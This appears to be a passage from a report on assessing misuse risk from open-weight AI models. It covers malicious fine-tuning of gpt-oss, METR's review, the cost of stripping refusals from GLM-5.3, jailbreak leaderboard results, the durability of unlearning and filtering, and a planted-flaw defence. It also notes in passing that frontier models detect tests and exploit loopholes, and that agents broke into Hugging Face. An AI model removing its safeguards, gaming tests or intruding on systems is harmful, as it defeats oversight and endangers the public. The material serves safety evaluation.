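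Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay mattered so much. Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 reached the same level and little visible harm followed in its first month. After a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, Lambert largely stood by this, but was nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. But GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months looking for weaknesses with better tools, whereas a leak in April would have given attackers the same tools at the start. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in April, and it is also what one would expect if the delay had worked.

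Which argument applies depends partly on who is deciding. A developer whose model only matches what people can already download can fairly say that its own release changes little. A developer about to publish the most capable open model yet has to count the harm for as long as its lead would last. A regulator needs the fixed baseline because it oversees all the releases. Suppose three companies each hold an equally capable model, and each publishes because the other two are about to. Each would find that its own release added no risk, even though attackers would have gained a model that nobody had made public before.

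## Measure what a modified model can do

The formula for added risk includes how much a model improves an attacker's chance of success, which depends on the version the attacker has. The developer of a closed model can test the product its customers use, with its standing instructions, refusal training and monitoring in place, because most attackers will face the same product. Someone who downloads weights may use a version the developer never made or tested. Tse and colleagues therefore ask open-weight developers to consider the whole range of versions others might make, and to measure the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights.

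Testers usually send a model a list of requests and grade its answers. *Model tampering attacks enable more rigorous evaluations of LLM capabilities*, by Che, Casper and colleagues, points out that this gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, since the testers may have missed a request that produces worse behavior. This method also can't fully cover open-weight models, because their users can change the weights as well as the request. In a tampering test, the developer alters its own model as an attacker might, then measures what the altered version can do.

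Tse and colleagues consider testing a model after hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They call the result a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract, but "better estimate" would be more accurate, because the test shows what one team achieved with its own data, money and time, and another team may do better.

The table applies this reasoning to each kind of release.

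| Release | Versions to test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The product as sold, and the model without its safeguards | Most attackers get the product, but some get past the safeguards or steal the weights |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning interface | Also a version tuned through the service, with the service's checks running | Customers can weaken the refusals |
| Gated download or open-weight | The model as released, a version that doesn't refuse, a version trained in the harmful field, and a compressed version | Holders can make or download any of these |
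| Open-source | The same, plus a retrained version if the model is small and specialised | The data and code make cheap retraining possible |

Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of tested ability than a closed one, because attackers can modify it and use it anywhere. That makes sense if the developer has tested only the version it plans to release. If it has also tested a modified version, lowering the threshold to account for modification would count the same risk twice, though wider access would still justify lowering it somewhat.

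### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of customisable, text-only models that can search the web and run code (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025), together with a detailed account of a tampering test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly finished copy of the larger model and tried to make it as capable as possible at causing harm, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They wanted to know how the modified model compared with other models, how much more ability a determined person could draw out after release, and how easily.

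OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker who has the seven-figure computing budget and technical skill described earlier, and who can also collect specialist data. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but can give it substantial further training. The researchers played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

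OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three areas of danger: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The study covers only biology and cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to a dangerous level and they thought extra training was unlikely to change that. The level that matters is "High", which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

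Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. They made one version that almost never refused unsafe requests and did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained for ability in biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and in cybersecurity, using 264 hacking puzzles and standard security software. They published only an outline of the training and did not release the modified weights.

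They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent an attacker who gets past its safeguards. They also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much a browser would help an open model.

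### The biology results

The main biology tests covered four abilities. Most of the questions were harmless but required skills that someone making a weapon would also need.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
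| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in unpublished laboratory procedures | Set by 12 experts with PhDs | Worse | Better, by a statistically significant margin |

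SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio finished before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so the tests don't include those models.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that releasing gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, but doesn't significantly advance the frontier. The modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models tested, so the study doesn't rule out added biological risk. Part of its lead came from unequal treatment. The researchers gave their own model extra training and a browser but did neither for the three rivals, so they understated what an attacker could get from those models. When the released gpt-oss had no browser, another open model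 matched or nearly matched it on most of the tests.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so a model that scores below o3 is probably below High as well. But comparing gpt-oss with o3 is little help in estimating what gpt-oss adds to the abilities of an attacker whom o3's safeguards would have stopped.

The study also checked whether OpenAI's filtering of the training data mattered. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability. After the researchers removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well in biology, so this mild filtering evidently made little difference. Wallace and colleagues add that an attacker might therefore not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology data, but they didn't test this.

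### The hacking results

The hacking tests used puzzles from security competitions, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. The researchers trained on the easier puzzles and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five simulated networks, in which an attacker must complete several steps in a row. Four were rated easy and one medium.

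Extra training raised the score on the professional puzzles by less than the margin of error. Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints.

The modified model's performance on biology had improved mainly because it stopped refusing and could use a browser. Neither change helped with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and the model trained to use a browser made no attempt to use it 74% of the time. Other methods of drawing out ability added at most four percentage points.

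An attacker can also try again after failing. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. A well-resourced attacker might manage that many attempts in private, but would probably be noticed making them on a live system.

Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. General progress in AI agents could therefore make open models much better at hacking even if nobody trained them for it.

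### Why the gpt-oss conclusion has expired

Open models have since become much better at long tasks. In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network once in ten runs (see the previous section). OpenAI's gpt-oss study used different networks, but no model in it completed even the easy ones unaided. In October, Epoch AI reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes.

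The closed models used for comparison have changed too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that developers have recently rated leading closed models High for both cyber and biological misuse, and that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind, depending on the ability. In 2025, it was reassuring if an open model scored below o3, because o3 was below High. Scoring just below today's best closed model isn't reassuring in the same way, because that model may already be rated High.

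### METR's review of the method

The independent evaluator METR reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. Each recommendation had to propose either better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities or additional tests. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

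The reviewers worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on a modified o4-mini. They could comment on how OpenAI planned to test gpt-oss, but had no gpt-oss results to check at that stage. They made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed a version that overestimated performance and retested all the models |
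| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more computing effort per question | Published this for one evaluation, by METR's account |
| State the attacker's computing power, expertise and data | Described the attacker in the paper |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
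| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but published no criteria |

METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA because an error in it could have changed a model's rating. OpenAI's o3 was close to the company's High threshold and had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA.

OpenAI counts nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's tally adds up to eight. The difference may come from the recommendation on clear criteria, which METR considers only partly addressed.

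When METR raised those criteria again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore compare gpt-oss with other models but can't check how close it came to being rated High. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests they share any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins.

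METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It reports that this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to how the criteria for rating a model High differed between an earlier draft and the published paper. Readers therefore can't tell what OpenAI changed on the point METR found unsatisfactory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* reports solid agreement among researchers that deeper access allows greater outside scrutiny, and that secure procedures can provide that access while protecting a developer's secrets.

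The review also left out important modifications by actors with more resources than the attacker in the study. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider such actors, whether they made a model more dangerous deliberately or by accident. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and publishes the new weights for others to develop further. The company might have private laboratory data, a larger budget than OpenAI assumed and a legitimate purpose. An attacker could then start from its model and avoid most of the expense of retraining. An assessor could cover this case by testing a version with much heavier scientific training, or by listing the publication of such a model as a reason to reopen the assessment.

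### How the safety gap grows with size

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduces software for measuring it. The team, from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tried the software on ten models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights.

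The ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to a model and have experts check the answers, but a public collection of such questions and answers would itself be dangerous. The toolkit estimates the result from two safer measurements:

*Effective dangerous capability = share of harmful requests the model complies with × share of related knowledge questions it answers correctly*

The harmful requests concern biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The knowledge questions come from a public multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 harmless questions in the same fields. The software records which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability, so it gets a usable answer even from a model that would have refused.

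In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy but raised compliance with harmful biology requests, typically from under 5% to as much as 95%.

These figures can illustrate why size matters. Suppose every model complies with 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% after modification. The smallest model, with 55% accuracy, would see its score rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of 0.49. The largest, with 85% accuracy, would go from about 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of 0.77. The released versions look almost equally harmless, although the larger model is much more accurate.

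Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in their measurements. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, while larger modified versions scored higher. The 70-billion-weight Llama was an exception because it complied with more requests even before modification. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should estimate the future gap before training, while they can still change the model's size.

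The score is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the chance that an attacker gets working instructions. Random guessing gets about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a model that knew nothing but complied with 95% of requests would still score about 0.24. A model may also answer harmless questions correctly but dangerous ones poorly, in which case the score exaggerates the danger.

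The study covers only two model families, both now old, whose safeguards weren't designed to resist tampering. Even with eight specialised chips, the researchers had to compress the 405-billion-weight model to modify it, and could use only some of their methods on it. Kimi K3 is about seven times as large, so a small outside laboratory would struggle to repeat the work on today's most important open models.

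Dombrowski and colleagues also looked at what developers had disclosed by July 2025. Meta reported testing Llama for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but gave no methods or results. Alibaba published a brief test of whether Qwen2.5 answered harmful requests. DeepSeek reported no safety tests. They found no sign that any of the three developers had tested its models with the safeguards removed.

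### RAND's survey of 37 model families

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a RAND publication, that developers still rely largely on evaluation practices designed for closed models. They proposed four approaches for open-weight models (PE1 to PE4) and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

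The count doesn't show that most of those models are dangerous, because it weights weak and strong models equally. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive tests and an outside audit for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones, standard tests for one that equals them, and simpler tests for one that is well behind. A missing tampering test matters far more for a model like GLM-5.3 than for one that can barely write a working program. The survey also ended before the release of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it doesn't cover how their developers tested them.

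### How capability tests mislead

Testers can underestimate a model by doing too little to draw out its abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have done so, because their training data was limited, their agent software was simple and they didn't add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Testers can also underestimate a model by modifying it badly. In FAR.AI's tests, one way of removing safeguards made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, while another hardly affected them. Multiple-choice scores didn't reveal the damage, so a developer that used only the more damaging method and graded only multiple-choice answers could overlook how useful a better-modified version would be.

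It helps to plot scores against effort. If the score is still rising when the testers stop, they haven't found the limit. But a flat line shows only that more of the same kind of effort wouldn't help. On the one biology test for which OpenAI published such a plot, having gpt-oss answer repeatedly and taking the most common answer brought no further improvement. On the hacking puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt worked, more attempts kept raising the score.

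A high score may also reflect copying if the test questions or answers were in the training data or the model can find them online. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking puzzles, and experts wrote TroubleshootingBench from procedures that aren't available online. Testers can also cause this problem themselves by training the model on test questions. OpenAI's biology training included questions from the public test that FAR.AI's toolkit uses to measure knowledge, so that test could not have given a fair score for the modified gpt-oss.

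A benchmark is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Tests that are too hard have the same problem. The 0% scores on OpenAI's simulated networks showed that none of the models could complete an attack unaided, but not which came closest. Testers can avoid this by scoring the individual steps of an attack, as the UK AI Security Institute did with its 32-step network.

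Refusals can look like inability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. Experts score about 20%, and a modified version of the model did better than they did. A developer that tested only the released version could have reported that the model had no ability in the subject. Developers should therefore report refusals separately from wrong answers and, for open weights, base their estimate of ability on a version that doesn't refuse. Test scores can still misstate ability after these changes because, as Tse and colleagues warn, frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

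Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Most of the biology questions are proxies for real work, and a model that answers them well may be little help to somebody in a laboratory. Random variation also made some of OpenAI's scores uncertain by several percentage points, so "no clear difference" between two models doesn't mean that they are equal.

Finally, a result can become outdated even if the weights stay the same. Giving gpt-oss a browser improved its biology scores, and better search tools or agent software could improve them again. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a model whenever its training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release change materially. The developer makes most of those changes, but if the weights are public, it should also watch for better tools made by other people and for derivatives with new abilities.

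Nobody can test every derivative. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that this is difficult because models are numerous and varied, new ones appear constantly, and tampering tests take a lot of computing power. A developer could start with the most downloaded derivatives, since a small share of providers accounts for most downloads of modified models, and add any that specialise in biology or hacking. It could also rerun a small, fixed set of tests on the original weights every few months, using the best agent software available at the time. If the scores rise sharply, the original assessment no longer describes what an attacker can do with the model.

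## Test how long the safeguards hold

Testing a modified model shows what an attacker could do without the safeguards, while durability tests measure how hard the safeguards are to remove. The invented example of break-ins at small companies relied on guesses about the share of attackers that a closed model's safeguards stop, and durability tests replace such guesses with measurements.

Almost every safeguard fails against somebody, so it is more useful to measure how much money, time and skill a specified attacker needs to defeat it, and how much ability the model loses in the process. These measures apply to both closed and open-weight models, although the attackers work differently. The assessor also needs to know how long the attacker's success lasts and who else can benefit from it.

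### Refusals in public weights

In refusal training, a developer shows a model many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until the model declines similar requests. The knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 hours of chip time, or roughly $4,400, to remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered one refused 2% to 12% and did just as well on science questions. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need about $1,200. Both sums fall in Zhang's second-lowest money tier. Most attackers wouldn't have to pay either, because altered copies appeared online within days of the release.

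Vonk also helps to interpret the 64% to 100% bypass rates that Fasano and colleagues reported for GLM-5.3. These rates come from three methods, and Anthropic's interface doesn't allow the two most successful. The fair comparison is therefore a 64% bypass rate for GLM-5.3 against no successful bypasses for Claude. If Claude faced 50 attempts, as GLM-5.3 did in each version of the test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

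Some open-weight models have few refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than American models did, and that it might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. The findings may differ because the two organisations set different tasks.

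Refusals can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and a model that refused all work resembling an attack might have been less useful.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates attempts to undo a safeguard and adjusts the weights so that those attempts fail. Developers use both to make hostile fine-tuning harder.

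The usual measure of resistance is the number of fine-tuning steps a safeguard survives, where a step is one update of the weights based on a small batch of examples. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, attackers have consistently undone leading refusal and unlearning methods within dozens of steps. Developers of new defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

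Some of that gap may come from comparing steps with examples. If each step uses 32 examples, 300 steps use 9,600 examples, which would put the outsiders' result within the range the inventors report. A durability claim is therefore hard to check if it doesn't give the batch size.

Qi and colleagues examined claims about safeguard durability in 2024, and *Open Technical Problems* cites their work for several reasons why those claims were too generous. Results depended heavily on the attack settings testers chose. Defences that held against one kind of tampering failed against another, and those that survived repeated fine-tuning tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

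Russinovich (2026) reviews later research in *Fool's Gold* and finds that existing defences still weaken when testers vary the attack. He also warns that a test can mislead unless the testers prepare the attack afresh against the defended model. Reusing an attack designed for the original model mainly shows that the defence has changed something.

A defence that survives thousands of steps may still add little to an attacker's costs. *Open Technical Problems* estimates that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The GLM-5.3 figure suggests that attacks on the largest models cost more, but the number of steps alone isn't enough to work out the cost.

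### Filtering the training data

The best-known evidence for filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by O'Brien and colleagues. The researchers filtered material about biological threats out of the training data in several stages, trained models on the rest, and then attacked the models with fine-tuning. The models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and filtering held up more than ten times as well as defences added after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

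An attacker who wants to teach the filtered material back to a model must first find it and recognise what is useful, so undoing the filtering probably takes more knowledge than money. Zhang's microbiology graduate could assemble a suitable collection of papers, but a criminal group with $50,000 and no scientific training might not know what to look for.

The main limit of filtering is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. Some unlearning methods blocked this in the model as released, but they didn't survive tampering. *Open Technical Problems* reports no known safeguard that withstands both supplied text and tampering.

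How much this limit matters depends on how well a model finds and uses documents on a subject it was not trained on. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. *Open Technical Problems* identified no direct test of this in large models. A fair test would compare a filtered model and an unfiltered one on the same realistic task with the same search tools.

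OpenAI's tampering test showed that filtering made little difference to gpt-oss. The obvious explanation is that about half the material in the biology datasets remained after filtering, but other explanations are possible. Developers seldom publish how much they filtered or what they spent on it, which makes comparison difficult. It is also unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. An assessor therefore needs to know how much hazardous material remained and how the model performed after hostile fine-tuning, not just that the developer filtered the data.

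Filtering may not help much against hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. This matters for a model such as GLM-5.3, whose main danger is hacking. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. Two weeks is long enough to improve refusals, but not to retrain a frontier model on different data. A developer that wants to rely on filtering has to choose it before training, and may learn that it failed only after a long and expensive run.

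### Making a tampered model unreliable

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, instead assumes that attackers will remove the refusals. His method, Fool's Gold, trains the model to behave normally until they do, and then to give fluent answers that contain a serious mistake. The attacker can't easily tell which answers are wrong, and acting on a wrong one wastes time and materials.

He tested the method on eight models from five families, using requests about chemical and biological hazards. Seven met his criteria. After tampering, 51% to 90% of their answers to new hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in tampered models without the defence.

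A more persistent attacker got further, recovering a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests on one of the better-protected models, and for 41.7% when the attacker could check each answer. Attackers recovered considerably more from some other models. The defence also doesn't protect against attackers who have their own verified information or against jailbreaks of the unmodified model, and it fails if the developer has ever published an unprotected version of the same model.

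Even so, the approach adds work that most durability tests don't measure, which is finding out whether an answer is true. But Fool's Gold also plants behaviour that stays hidden until a particular change triggers it, much like the backdoors that auditors look for. The developer would have to disclose this behaviour, or an outsider who modified the model for legitimate safety research could get false answers without knowing why.

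### Closed models in 2026

The most detailed recent comparison of closed models is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). In July 2026, the team tested four models on 360 harmful requests, divided equally among biology, chemistry, explosives, hacking, and radiological and nuclear threats. They looked for universal jailbreaks, defined as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the requests in one area. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from known components, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

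| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert's attacks worked far more often than random ones on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random attacks worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. A durability figure reported without the attacker's skill level could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

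*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as drawing out harmful information in every area tested. The full report makes a weaker claim. It counts a jailbreak even if it works in only one area, and the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 produced none that met the threshold for biology.

Finding zero universal jailbreaks in biology is weak evidence that Grok 4.5 is safe there. FAR.AI used automated graders, which agreed with human graders on 89% of a sample of 600 answers. They rarely mistook a failed attack for a success, but they missed 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The graders presumably do better on the clearest successes, since ten biology attacks passed the threshold on an earlier model,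 Grok 4.3.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have limits too. By the method FAR.AI uses for its margins of error, zero successes in 1,000 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of almost 0.4%. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which a determined person would surely try. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an earlier talk, Davies reported that the UK AI Security Institute's experts had eventually broken every frontier model they tested. Within six months, the time they needed had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break. More capable models weren't much harder to break, and Davies attributes the gains to engineering investment.

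FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker. Jailbreaks used to make some models noticeably worse at their tasks, but Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable.

They recommend several layers of defence: filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. Layers help most if they fail on different attacks. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful answers will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same answers. A durability test should therefore measure the whole system as well as each layer.

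### Faults that a developer can repair

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic $4,400, about 76 times the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5. Anyone can keep using an altered copy of GLM-5.3, whereas xAI can fix Grok 4.5 for all its users at once, so attackers have to search for another jailbreak. Comparing only the first attacker's costs therefore makes the open-weight model look better protected than it is.

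This gives a rough way to compare them over time:

*Cost of access over a year = cost of finding a way in × number of times the attacker has to find one*

Suppose an attacker finds jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro at the average cost of $278 each, and Google fixes each one after a month. Twelve searches would cost about $3,300 a year. If Google never notices the first jailbreak, the attacker pays only $278. With a downloaded model, the attacker pays at most once to remove the refusals, although running the model still costs money. This calculation assumes that every search costs the same, but a good fix should make the next search more expensive.

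A repair has to address what many attacks have in common, because fixing one of the 385 expert jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 would leave the other 384. Changes between versions can also have mixed results. The expert found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas, and random search found more ways past it overall. After a repair, testers need to rerun the whole set of tests, not only the attack that prompted it.

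The developer also has to hear about the fault. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) find in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. An assessor can ask the developer of a closed model how outsiders report faults, how long recent repairs took, and whether it tested those repairs.

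An open-weight developer can make full use of such a report only before release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8. Z.ai could use the findings to improve its next model or its own hosted service, but not to change the copies people had already downloaded. Outside durability tests of public weights therefore need to finish early enough for the developer to act on the results before release.

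### What a durability report should contain

Calling safeguards "robust" means little unless the report gives the test conditions. The table lists the minimum for a fair report on either kind of model.

| Item | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | Money, working hours, skill, computing power and specialist data; for closed models, also whether monitoring and bans were active | The expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 worked about 12 times as often as random ones |
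| Range of tests | Which broad kinds of attack the testers tried and left out, and whether they prepared them for this model | A defence can hold against one kind and fail against another |
| Repeats | Number of attempts, variation between them, and the best result as well as the average | An attacker who can retry in private needs only one success |
| Remaining capability | Performance on difficult tasks after the attack, and the accuracy of harmful answers as judged by qualified people | A model that complies but gives wrong answers is less useful to an attacker |
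| Uncertainty | Margins of error, graders' mistakes and what a result of zero can rule out | FAR.AI's graders missed a third of real successes in biology |

A closed developer should also report how quickly it can repair a fault. An open-weight developer should assume that it can't repair one, and should report what it takes to remove the safeguards separately from what it takes to use a copy that somebody else has altered.

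The report should also show how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a developer could improve its results by making the model refuse almost everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that balances refusals of harmful requests against refusals of harmless ones, and includes a test under common adversarial techniques. The index can help customers choose a model, but it can't replace the separate figures. Refusal rates also don't show what happens after someone removes the refusals.

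Testers can do all of this without publishing instructions for an attack. They can name the general type of attack publicly and give the details to the developer, as FAR.AI did with its full transcripts.

This invented example shows how an assessor might use such a report. Two engineers with $5,000 and two weeks try six kinds of tampering on an open-weight model, ten times each. The most effective kind costs an average of $190 per attempt and cuts refusals of harmful requests from 94% to 7%. The refusal rate after individual attempts ranges from 3% to 15%. The altered model solves difficult chemistry problems nearly as well as before. The engineers have no specialist data and don't try to teach the model anything new.

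The assessor can conclude that the refusals wouldn't stop a criminal group with $50,000 and similar skills, or anyone who downloads that group's copy. The assessor needs a separate test to find out whether a team with its own laboratory data could restore knowledge that the developer had filtered out.

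## Test scenarios with people and realistic tasks

Capability and durability tests measure what a model knows and how readily it answers. Misuse also depends on the user, who has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and then do the work. The formula for added risk includes the change in an attacker's chance of success, and tests without people provide only indirect evidence of that change.

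### What each kind of test can show

Zhang names three main methods of testing for misuse in weapons and hacking: automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials. Simulated environments, such as the practice networks AISI used to test hacking, are a fourth method.

| Test | How it works | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | A program sends fixed questions and grades the answers | What a model knows and will answer, cheaply and for many models | Whether a person could get those answers and use them |
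| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to draw harmful help out of a model | That a dangerous answer is possible | How often other users would get it, and what it adds to a web search |
| Simulated environment | A model, or a person with one, works through a task in a safe imitation of the real setting | Whether they can complete a chain of steps | How real defenders, equipment and consequences would change the result |
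| Randomised trial | Chance decides which participants get a model | How much access to the model changed their performance | Whether other people, tasks or models would give the same result |

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-teaming exercises usually stop once harmful content appears and rarely measure what people could do with ordinary tools alone. An alarming answer from such an exercise may therefore provide nothing that a web search wouldn't, or may be useful only to the specialist who obtained it.

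A randomised trial deals with this by giving one group a model and the other only the existing tools. Because people are assigned at random, the groups should be alike on average, and a large enough difference in their results is probably due to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a trial can still fail if people in the comparison group secretly use AI, a company updates the model halfway through, or researchers measure something easy to score instead of the skill they care about. It advises treating a single trial as evidence about one combination of people, task and model.

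Trials are also slow and expensive, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) stresses. The laboratory trial described next took eight weeks, and its results came out almost six months after it ended. Few developers would hold back a finished model that long, so trials will often test its predecessor, and developers will have to use quicker tests to judge how much the new model differs.

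### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI models, and the staff who scored the work didn't know which group each participant was in.

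The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring an amount of RNA. Together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked.

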